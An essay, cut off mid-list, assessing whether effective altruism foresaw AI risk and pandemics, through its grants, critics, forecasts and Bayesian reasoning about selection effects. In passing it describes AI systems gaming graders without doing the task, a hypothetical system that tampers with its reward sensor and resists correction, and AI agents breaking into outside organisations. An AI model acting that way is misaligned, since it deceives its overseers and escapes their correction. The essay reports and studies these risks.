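# Effective altruism's record of early bets on AI risk, pandemics and digital sentience

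## The claim of foresight and how to test it

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they think most effective. Much of the moral argument came from a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer. He wrote that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, and that people in rich countries are always in a similar position, because cheap measures against disease would save children far away. The name dates from around 2011, when Giving What We Can and a careers charity, 80,000 Hours, set up a joint parent body and voted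 to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism.

MacAskill describes how the movement chooses causes in *Effective Altruism*, an introduction for newcomers. A problem ranks higher the bigger it is, the more of it extra resources would solve, and the less money and work it already gets. Cancer research does poorly on neglect because governments and companies already spend so much on it, while farmed animals do well because they receive about 0.01% of American philanthropy. People who search competently for neglected problems will hold many concerns that few others share. Some of those concerns will later become popular, which is not very surprising by itself.

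Effective altruism's main causes are global health and poverty, the welfare of farmed animals, and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Among existential risks, effective altruists worry most about AI and engineered pandemics, which are caused by pathogens that people have deliberately made or modified. A smaller group studies digital sentience, the possible capacity of AI systems to have experiences that matter morally. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI now gets the most emphasis, but Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, points out in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has received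 much more money for years.

### Who counts

Effective altruism has no formal membership, and according to its own introductory page, *What are the best ways to help others?*, no organisation or individual defines it or speaks for it. This makes its record hard to draw up. The hardest group to place is the rationalist community, which formed around blogs such as LessWrong and tries to reason more accurately by studying probability and bias. Its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was warning about AI before effective altruism had a name. Many people belong to both groups, though some members of each reject the other's label. If the rationalists are included, the record on AI starts in the 2000s and must also cover whatever else those writers got wrong. If they are excluded, effective altruists look more like early and generous backers of someone else's idea.

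Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raises the same difficulty. eNCA describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a key figure in the movement's early days who now keeps a distance from it. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of effective altruism, but she told *Wired* in 2025 that "I don't identify with that terminology." Including Anthropic on the list would mean including both its safety research and its part in the race to build stronger AI.

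MacAskill counts anyone who acts on a certain mindset (impartial, truth-seeking, concerned with scale) as part of effective altruism, whatever they call themselves. This is a reasonable way to measure influence, but it also includes people the movement would rather forget. A fair count has to use the same definition for hits and misses.

### The claim and the quarrel over it

MacAskill made the case for foresight in a March 2026 post for the ten-year edition of the book *Doing Good Better*. MacAskill wrote that most people regarded worry about pandemics and AI as fringe, even paranoid, when the book first came out, but that the six years up to 2026 had shown the early concern to be "very farsighted". MacAskill added that biosecurity, AI safety and AI governance would be far smaller fields without that early concern, but granted that the effect is hard to quantify and that claims about what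 would otherwise have happened need caveats.

Matthew Adelstein, who writes the blog Bentham's Bulldog, went further in an essay of early 2026, rating the movement's "epistemics", its habits of forming and checking beliefs, as very good. Adelstein argued that the sceptics who had mocked effective altruists for fearing a machine god were wrong, and that the movement had warned of both leading explanations for COVID-19, a laboratory leak and the farming of animals. The essay urged readers not to laugh at the movement's next strange idea, because "we might soon be vindicated." This last step matters most in practice, because a good record would be a reason to take the movement's newer warnings seriously. MacAskill, for example, has since listed further neglected problems of the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

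The two statements are not independent. Forethought's page on Matthew Adelstein lists him as a visiting scholar from February to July 2026 at the research group, which studies the arrival of very advanced AI. Forethought's page on William MacAskill lists him as a senior research fellow there and a co-founder of Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Adelstein discloses the connection, takes several examples from a talk by MacAskill, and cites personal knowledge of MacAskill's carefulness as part of the evidence. Former sceptics are somewhat better witnesses. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom eNCA interviewed at an effective altruism conference, had found the movement's turn to AI off-putting but now says "I was totally wrong about it". The journalist Dylan Matthews also changed his mind.

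Critics make three main objections. The first is that defenders remember only the bets that succeeded. The second is that the community misjudged Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire it held up as a model until his exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. The third is that effective altruists' work on AI may have added to the danger, since some of those who feared the technology funded or joined the companies building it.

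In September 2026 this became a public dispute. Several leaders of AI companies had called for slower development, and the US Defense Department replied on X, "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian", and that President Trump's adviser David Sacks placed groups with ties to the movement in a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, described a memo circulating in the White House in which an outside political adviser to Trump charged that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families". Nolan and Forlini read the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.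 The movement was also attacked from the left, where Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's rich had embraced it as an excuse for hoarding wealth.

Singer replied in October, in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), that the movement had been right about AI for some time. According to Singer, it had warned a decade earlier that AI would not necessarily do what people want, and the recent break-ins by AI agents at outside organisations confirmed that warning.

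Very little in this exchange tests the record. The memo mostly attacks values, and facts about shrimp or foreigners have no bearing on whether anyone foresaw these risks. Singer cites polls, and Nolan and Forlini mention one in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. A poll like that shows that the worry has spread, but not that it is correct. The two camps agree that the movement spread concern about AI, though both have reasons to exaggerate its influence. The memo's author blames the movement for the fear of AI, and Brandes credits it, saying that without "those pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously today.

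### Four questions in one

"We were right about AI" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

*Did effective altruists notice the problem early?* Dates can settle this question. It is the easiest of the four tests to pass, because effective altruists deliberately look for neglected problems.

One test is whether effective altruists' specific beliefs were accurate. Someone may be right that AI will matter a great deal but wrong about when, what kind of system it will be, and how it will go wrong. Singer's claim that AI would not always follow its makers' wishes is modest, and events support it. The belief that AI may well end humanity is far stronger and remains unresolved. Being right about the modest belief does not count as being right about the stronger one, though people on both sides often argue as if it did.

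*Did the action help?* People can correctly foresee a danger and still spend money on it without reducing it, or even make it worse. MacAskill's remark about the size of the new research fields comes closest to an answer, but a field can be large without reducing the risk it studies.

One test is whether the view was contrarian at the time, since credit for insight depends on how many others had it. Health agencies were planning for influenza pandemics before effective altruism existed, but in 2015 few institutions gave much thought to controlling advanced AI. Adelstein compares effective altruists with left-wing activists, who put climate change and species loss first, but epidemiologists would be a harder group to outdo at spotting pandemic risk.

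None of the four questions applies to longtermism, one of Adelstein's examples. The view that improving the far future is a top moral priority is largely a judgement about values. Philosophers can argue for or against it, but no event will prove it right, so its popularity among effective altruists is not evidence of foresight.

### How much a hit is worth

The standard way to weigh a piece of evidence is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. An observer starts with some odds on the claim and multiplies them by the ratio:

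new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a certain community has an unusual gift for spotting neglected problems. Suppose also that 60% of a gifted community's bets succeed, compared with 20% of an ordinary community's (these figures are invented). If the observer picks one bet in advance and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. The odds rise to 3 to 4, which is a 43% chance that the community is gifted.

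Now suppose the community places ten separate bets, and the observer hears only that at least one succeeded. A gifted community would almost certainly have a success to report, but an ordinary one would too, 89% of the time. The ratio drops to about 1.1, so the observer should raise their estimate that the community is gifted only from 20% to 22%. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when people remember and count successes more readily than failures, even though the reported success may be real.

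A full list of bets corrects the bias from counting only successes, and it can raise or lower an observer's confidence that the community is gifted. Each failure halves the odds that it is, because gifted communities fail 40% of the time and ordinary ones 80%. Six successes in ten bets would raise the observer's probability to about 92%. Two in ten would lower it to below 1%, even though those two successes might sound impressive if reported alone.

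Concern about pandemics and concern about AI both grew from one line of argument about existential risk, so the two bets are not independent, and multiplying their ratios would count some of the same insight twice. Many bets also have no result yet. The ratio's denominator depends on what everyone else believed, so it matters whether a view was contrarian. If most informed people would have made the same correct prediction, the ratio is close to 1.

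### What the evidence can bear

Dated documents are the best protection against flattering memory. A book, a grant or a change of career shows what someone thought and when, and sometimes how firmly. MacAskill's introduction carries no date, but its notes cite a web page updated in March 2018, so the text cannot be older than that. It names bioterrorism with a lethal, contagious virus and AGI with misaligned goals as existential risks, and describes such risks as low in probability and extremely great in scale. This is a reason to take precautions, and a pandemic two years later makes them look wise, but the introduction did not forecast one. Anyone who searches a large archive for successful predictions will find some, and the documents do not supply the total number of predictions to compare them with.

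Grants are better evidence of early concern than essays because they cost money. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, as Scribner notes, five years before ChatGPT appeared. The grant is strong evidence that the funder took AI seriously early. Critics also cite it when they argue that the movement fed the AI race, and the grant's date does not show which interpretation is right.

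Graded forecasts record a forecaster's failures as well as successes. The forecaster states a probability and a deadline, and someone else scores the result. Forecasters can then be compared on identical questions, which hardly any other evidence allows. But the questions have to resolve clearly and fairly soon, and a correct forecast of human extinction could never be scored because no one would be alive to do it. Graded forecasts therefore test whether a person can predict events within the next year or so, and only weakly test whether that person can tell which obscure problem deserves a career.

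Case histories, such as that of FTX, can show how judgement failed, including who had doubts, who stood to gain and which checks were missing. But a single case cannot establish a failure rate, and everyone who studies it already knows the outcome. Adelstein argues in the movement's defence that most people, including those in financial markets, failed to see the fraud coming. This is fair up to a point, because the logic already applied to hits also applies to mistakes. A mistake that nearly everyone made reveals little about the movement unless its members had warnings or access that others lacked.

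Whether the action helped depends on what would have happened had effective altruists not acted, which nobody can observe. Brandes's remark about the pioneers is a claim about this counterfactual, made without a supporting argument. A more careful version would include the people and institutions likely to have taken up the problem anyway, roughly when they would have done so, and an estimate of the difference the extra years made. For AI, the candidates include researchers who were writing about the danger before the movement had a name, so the answer depends partly on whether they count as members.

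## Early writing, grants and careers on AI risk

Warnings about intelligent machines go back to the first years of computing. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in *Science* in 1960 that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. He concluded that it would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

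Turing, Wiener and Good had stated most of the later argument about AI risk before Eliezer Yudkowsky or the philosopher Nick Bostrom was born, so the idea did not originate in effective altruism. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom each built an organisation around the problem, which none of the earlier three had done.

### A small institute

Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute originally planned to build AGI itself, and Yudkowsky came to fear AI only later. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel recounts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and destroy humanity by default, and hoped that a superintelligence would come first.

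Bostrom approached the subject from ethics. His essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that the future could hold so many lives that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which became the main academic center for the subject.

The effort was tiny. The Singularity Institute's budget for 2009 was $541,080, and it lost $118,803 of that to theft. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed its staff about all their activities, the first one listed was a plan for a panel of experts to sort out the academic literature on topics such as diet. As late as October 2013, according to a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2013), three people ran MIRI's administration, Yudkowsky was about to write up a list of open problems, and another researcher was developing "probabilistic metamathematics".

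### GiveWell says no

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, and that year people from Yudkowsky's circle told them about AI risk. In his first short verdict, on the blog of GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks, that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, and that the Singularity Institute was not a strong place to give, but he promised to keep learning. A year later, in an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn pressed him by quoting Moshe Looks, Google's lead AGI developer, who had told fellow developers that they really should listen to Yudkowsky.

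Karnofsky was still unconvinced in May 2012, when he posted a long review on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the charity. The institute wanted a theory of "Friendliness" that would let someone build an all-powerful AI with safe goals. Karnofsky wrote that even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked a proof that the AI was safe, he would put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them in stages.

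Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some measurable goal, given its data, and displays the answer for a person to consider, as Google Maps displays a route. An agent makes the same calculation and carries the action out. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he saw no reason to assume that AGI would be an agent. He also doubted that AI would arrive in one sudden jump, and gave odds of over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up irrelevant.

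In the rest of the review, Karnofsky criticized the institute's competence. It had few publications, few impressive endorsements and, in his view, an unearned belief in its own superior rationality. He concluded that withholding money would probably help the institute's mission more than giving it would. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, conceded that most of the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing.

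Other readers disputed the point about tools. In the comments under the review, Yudkowsky argued that calling a system a tool does not make its mathematics easier to get right. A system administrator wrote that people usually automate a task by writing a program that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, giving it the power to act with as little human input as possible. Something close to this happened with language models a decade later, when companies first released chatbots that answered questions and then let the same models run code and use other software.

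Karnofsky rejected the Singularity Institute and its argument, though he called existential risk in general a fairly promising area for donors. But the institute was then almost the only charity working on AI risk, so the cause got no money from GiveWell's recommendations.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

By 2016 Karnofsky had become the leading advocate for work on AI risk among large donors, and ran the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016) explains in detail how his view changed. In 2012 he had believed that any topic so important must have experts, and that if the experts ignored MIRI, they must have strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues turned out to be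 mostly uninterested in AI risk or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that greatly exceed people in virtually every field and the difficulty of controlling them. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, found it a clearer version of what MIRI had been arguing for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it won wide and favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that matching a machine's values to human ones was a real problem. The published criticisms struck Karnofsky as weak, and none used his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 brought AI researchers together with people worried about AI risk, and reports from it persuaded him that there were no hidden counterarguments.

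Most of this evidence was about people. Karnofsky had first taken the experts' silence as a sign of hidden objections. When he found none, he took it as a sign of neglect. The correction was reasonable, but busy researchers will leave a strange argument unanswered whether it is good or bad, so the lack of a rebuttal only weakly supports it. The technical evidence was more direct. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools, and deep learning produced systems whose workings were very hard to inspect. Both developments undercut what he had written in 2012.

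Karnofsky may also have counted the same evidence twice. He acknowledges that his growing respect for effective altruists made him more willing to believe their arguments about AI, and that their apparent success with AI was one of the main reasons for that respect. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, formerly of Bostrom's institute, but judged the change in his social circle a minor influence. He wrote in 2016 that the case was far from settled and that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones.

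### The bet of 2016

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) set out what Open Philanthropy was betting on. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more concrete definition included AI that could do, at similar cost, the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, with moderate confidence. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more.

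AI researchers gave timelines at least as short as Open Philanthropy's. In the survey that Karnofsky considered the most useful, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked leading researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines doing most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky distrusted these answers as off-the-cuff, but they mean Open Philanthropy's timeline was ordinary among experts. The organization was unusual in treating a 10% chance as a reason to act.

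A companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, explained the priority. Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm. He worried about misuse by authoritarians or terrorists, and about accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal, though he did not think a globally catastrophic accident very likely. He accepted that transformative AI might be more than a hundred years away, in which case the work could easily be futile. He supported the work because the stakes were very large, transformative AI had a real chance of arriving early, and few people were working on the problem, most of them at organisations with ties to effective altruism.

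The 2016 bet was mainly one of senior staff time, and Karnofsky was not sure that he would find large grants to make. The sums from those years bear him out:

- Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 for research grants on keeping AI beneficial, and Open Philanthropy added money to the same programme.
- In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended over $100 million of grants on all subjects, apart from gifts to GiveWell's top charities, according to a talk published by Open Philanthropy (2017).
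- One of its AI grants that year, which appears in *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)*, gave $32,000 to a group studying strategic questions about advanced AI.
- In 2017 it made the $30 million grant to OpenAI.
- For 2019, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that AI took about a tenth of the movement's spending of some $416 million, while global health took over two-fifths.
- By 2024 Open Philanthropy listed more than 240 grants on AI risk.

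Effective altruism's money arrived earlier than that of governments and other foundations, but well after the far larger sums from industry. Before Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority, Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind for $500 million and OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion. Karnofsky first acted on the argument at scale nine years after hearing it.

### The Matthews case

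Dylan Matthews was one of the first journalists to write about effective altruism, which he knew mainly as a movement of people who gave to global health charities. In 2015 he attended its Effective Altruism Global conference, held at Google's campus in Mountain View from 31 July to 2 August. The main panel, on AI takeover, featured Bostrom, Russell, Musk and Nate Soares of MIRI. Matthews left worried about where the movement was heading and wrote a critical article for Vox, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*. NextBillion (2015) reprinted its opening.

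Attendees told Matthews that even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction beat any amount of work on poverty, because as many as 10^52 people might live in the future. With that many people, cutting the risk by one part in 10^43 is worth a billion lives in expectation. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) quotes at length from Matthews's objection that such reasoning can justify almost anything. By the same logic, a wizard who demands $10 to save humanity by magic should get the money, since even an absurdly small chance that the wizard is honest outweighs the cost. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's Mugging.

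He also complained that a group of programmers had concluded that the world most needed more computer science. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2015) quoted him as writing that the movement's ideas increasingly "reflect the class position and interests of the movement's members".

The replies came within weeks. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex objected that anyone who gives a probability with seventeen zeroes is claiming enormous confidence, which Matthews had not justified. In *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), MIRI called it a misconception that the case for working on AI relied on low-probability catastrophes. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism answered that people focused on AI were a minority of the movement and that nobody should dismiss global poverty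 as a "rounding error", a phrase Matthews had heard from several attendees. They accepted that effective altruists could be self-congratulatory.

Matthews accurately described a bad argument from tiny probabilities that many people were making, but he missed the better argument, which relied on larger ones. Karnofsky reports that most of the MIRI supporters he met in the early years argued from infinitesimal chances, although MIRI itself rejected that argument. He also reports that key staff at MIRI and Bostrom's institute generally thought the main scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%.

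His point about programmers has more lasting value. People who work with computers tend to notice problems with computers, whether or not they have a general talent for finding neglected problems. If that is why this community noticed AI, its success is weaker evidence of how it would do in a field far from its members' jobs.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, published in April 2026, Matthews withdrew his criticism, calling it "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He recalled meeting Chris Olah, who later helped found the study of what happens inside neural networks; Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student and now responsible for the personality of Anthropic's Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, who later founded the safety group Redwood Research. Askell and Shlegeris moved to AI safety full time some years later. In Matthews's view, all three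 made a heavy personal bet that succeeded beyond anything he had imagined.

He blames two habits of thought. First, he had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he believed, or less interested in it. Second, he was biased against anything that sounded like futurism, and dismissed arguments that needed several leaps of imagination. His remedy is to take this community's strange predictions much more seriously, without accepting them all. He still doubts that AI will soon direct robot factories in the desert, and does not expect growth of 30% a year.

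A retraction by a prominent critic is good evidence, but two things weaken it. First, Matthews works for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of the cause he once criticised, though he discloses this in the essay and does not make grants on AI safety. According to its staff page, he joined in December 2025, four months before the essay, as associate program officer for abundance and growth. Second, he admits that he does not remember everyone he met in 2015. The people he does recall became prominent, and attendees who made a similar bet and achieved little would be easier to forget.

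The habits Matthews gives up also have some merit. Most fringe warnings that banks and scientists ignore turn out to be wrong, and Matthews mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, as futurists whose speculation went badly wrong. One serious failure is a reason to trust these habits less, but how much less depends on how often they lead to the right answer, which Matthews does not try to estimate in the essay.

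Other members of the movement also changed their minds. Jeff Kaufman had argued for focusing on global poverty at the same 2015 conference, but in *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022) he wrote that he was no longer happy with how his talk had treated existential risk.

### How contrarian the view was

AI researchers were divided on AI risk, so effective altruists did not overturn a single view held across the profession. Some researchers openly thought the worry absurd. Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, in a remark Karnofsky quotes. But Russell agreed with Bostrom's basic point in 2014, and Looks had praised Yudkowsky years earlier. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, was already discussing safer designs in the comments on one of Yudkowsky's posts.

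Most researchers had no considered view. Karnofsky found no academic field to which the risks of advanced AI clearly belonged, and little in the culture of machine learning that rewarded thinking about them. Effective altruists therefore took up a question that almost nobody had the job of answering, rather than out-arguing experts who had studied it. They still deserve credit, since very few others volunteered, and this suggests that the movement's advantage lies in problems that no profession clearly covers. It is weaker evidence that its members would outperform specialists who have worked on a problem for years.

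### The early picture and the AI that arrived

By late 2026, AI is clearly an important problem. The strongest models work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. More than a billion people use AI. Concern has grown as the models have improved. Company leaders now ask for slower development, and presidents' advisers attack them for it. AI does not yet do most of the world's paid work, so the transformation Karnofsky described has not happened. But ten years into his twenty-year window, his 10% estimate looks too low.

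The early writers were also right that it is hard to tell a machine what one wants. Karnofsky's 2016 post described how a system trained to maximise a reward might learn to tamper with the sensor reporting the reward and then resist correction. Developers now regularly see a milder form of this when models satisfy the grader without doing the task. Wiener had made the general point in 1960, but the later writers described specific failures that engineers could look for.

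Early writers on AI risk were mostly wrong about the route to powerful AI. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team finding a few deep insights and building "a brain in a box in a basement", which would then rewrite its own code and soon transform the world. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and accumulated content. He did not foresee deep learning either, but, as Garfinkel argues, Hanson's side of the debate fits the following decade better. The idea that AI would speed up its own development has held up better than the idea that this would take little hardware. Matthews puts investment in AI infrastructure for 2026 at $650 billion to $700 billion.

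Early writers on AI risk also did not have language models in mind. They assumed an AI would have an explicit goal that its designers would have to write down exactly. Companies instead train models on vast amounts of human writing and then shape their behaviour with examples and feedback. These models can describe human values quite well, but it is hard to get them to act on those values reliably. The Singularity Institute's early technical work, which included a new programming language called Flare and designs for a "seed AI", contributed little to today's systems. In 2012 Karnofsky predicted that the institute's theories would most likely prove irrelevant, and he was right about its early designs. But he was badly wrong to give over 90% odds that the question of an AI's goals would itself cease to matter.

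### Whether to trust the pioneers

In a 2022 essay, Garfinkel asked what these errors imply for Yudkowsky's later views. Yudkowsky had recently announced that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and many newcomers seemed to believe it because he did. Besides nanotechnology by 2010, the earlier predictions Garfinkel reviewed included Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast that his own small team would build an AI surpassing humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had allowed that economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Garfinkel saw a tendency toward dramatic and overconfident claims, and concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

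Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked, so they cannot show how often Yudkowsky was right. In the discussion that followed, he acknowledged that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how much people should defer. After other researchers offered a more favourable reading of one example, which concerned using theorems on rational choice to predict how AI will behave, he also said he might drop it.

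The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole method. He argued that in new fields "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made a large claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought pioneers are useful mainly for showing others which ideas to take seriously, and for that he would follow Yudkowsky's general direction over almost anyone's. He pointed out that the effective altruism community had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. This shows that Yudkowsky was influential, but a persuasive person can move a community whether or not he is right.

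Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the exact numbers matter a great deal to funders. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing extinction by pandemic is useful in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value. Funders would therefore abandon pandemic work if they accepted Yudkowsky's figure, but not if they accepted Shah's.

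Garfinkel added that "one way to be early is to simply be excessively confident", which applies to any group with a reputation for foresight. People who need less evidence reach true conclusions sooner but also reach more false ones. Yudkowsky's fears of nanotechnology and AI both came from that readiness to believe, and an outsider in the late 1990s would have struggled to tell which of the two to fund. Karnofsky waited longer and so avoided paying for Flare and the seed AI, but he also missed most of a decade in which a few million dollars would have multiplied the size of the field.

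## Pandemic preparedness before and during COVID-19

Few people besides effective altruists worked on AI risk in the early years, but governments, universities and large charities had studied pandemics for decades. An early effective altruist document about pandemics is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than an early one about AI risk.

### Warnings before 2020

In July 2008, three years before effective altruism had a name, the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers to an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100.

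| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |

The participants thought an engineered pandemic was half as likely as a natural one to kill a million people, but forty times as likely to kill everyone. They probably underestimated the risk from natural pandemics. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 each killed about a million people or more, and at a rate of three a century, the chance of another before 2100 is over 90%. The participants also thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely than engineered pandemics to cause extinction, though nobody has yet built such weapons. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution.

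Nine years later, two researchers at the institute asked whether preventing extinction by disease was a good use of money. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the risk in three ways:

- *The 2008 survey.* They took over its medians, including the 2% for engineered pandemics.
- *Dangerous research.* The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had put the yearly chance that an accident in American research on potential pandemic pathogens would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to cover deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe. That gives a yearly risk between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million.
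- *Past attacks and wars.* Death tolls from terrorism roughly follow a power law, in which an attack ten times as deadly is rarer by a constant factor, about three for biological and chemical weapons. They extended this curve to attacks that kill 5 billion people, assumed one attack a year, and supposed that a tenth of those extreme attacks would lead to extinction. The result is a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million. The same method applied to wars gives 5 in 10 million.

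To price prevention, they divided its cost by the number of life-years it would save in expectation:

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

The paper estimates that decent human and animal health systems worldwide would cost $250 billion over a century, and assumes that this spending would remove 1% of the risk of human extinction in that period. Extinction would destroy an estimated 10^16 life-years. If the risk is 2%, as in the survey, each life-year saved costs about 12 cents. With the lowest estimate of the risk, the cost is $1,600. Spending the same money to prevent ordinary bioterrorist incidents would cost millions of dollars per life-year.

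Toby Ord finished *The Precipice* before the outbreak and published it in March 2020. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI. His estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 200 times the highest estimate that Millett and Snyder-Beattie derived from past attacks, wars or laboratory accidents.

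### The grants and the rest of the field

Open Philanthropy began working on biosecurity in 2015. Its main grantee was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a think tank founded in 1998. In October 2016 it gave the center $2.7 million for a fellowship for future leaders in biosecurity. In January 2017 it gave the center another $16 million over three years, its largest biosecurity grant up to then. That March it gave $3.5 million to a similar center at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Johns Hopkins center in September 2019 with a grant it now lists at $20.2 million, a figure it updated in 2022.

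Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains the $16 million grant to the center. Open Philanthropy's staff saw little recent work on global catastrophes and little independent policy research of any kind. The center relied mostly on government contracts, which took up its leaders' time and somewhat limited their freedom to speak. It planned to spend a third of its funds and staff time on catastrophic risks and the rest on general preparedness, and it was less concerned with the worst cases than Open Philanthropy was.

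These sums were large for a think tank, raising the center's yearly budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million. They were tiny compared with the almost $13 billion that the US government expected to spend on health security in 2017, according to figures that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite. Todd estimated that the movement spent $41 million on biosecurity in 2019, about the same as on AI.

Nor was the worry new. Koblentz, in *Biosecurity Reconsidered*, recounts that the US National Security Council declared HIV/AIDS a threat to national security in February 2000, partly because of an intelligence assessment that new infectious diseases would endanger Americans over the next 20 years. Other institutions came much closer to describing COVID-19:

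- In 2007 Vincent Cheng and other microbiologists in Hong Kong called the SARS-like viruses in horseshoe bats, combined with the eating of exotic mammals in southern China, a time bomb.
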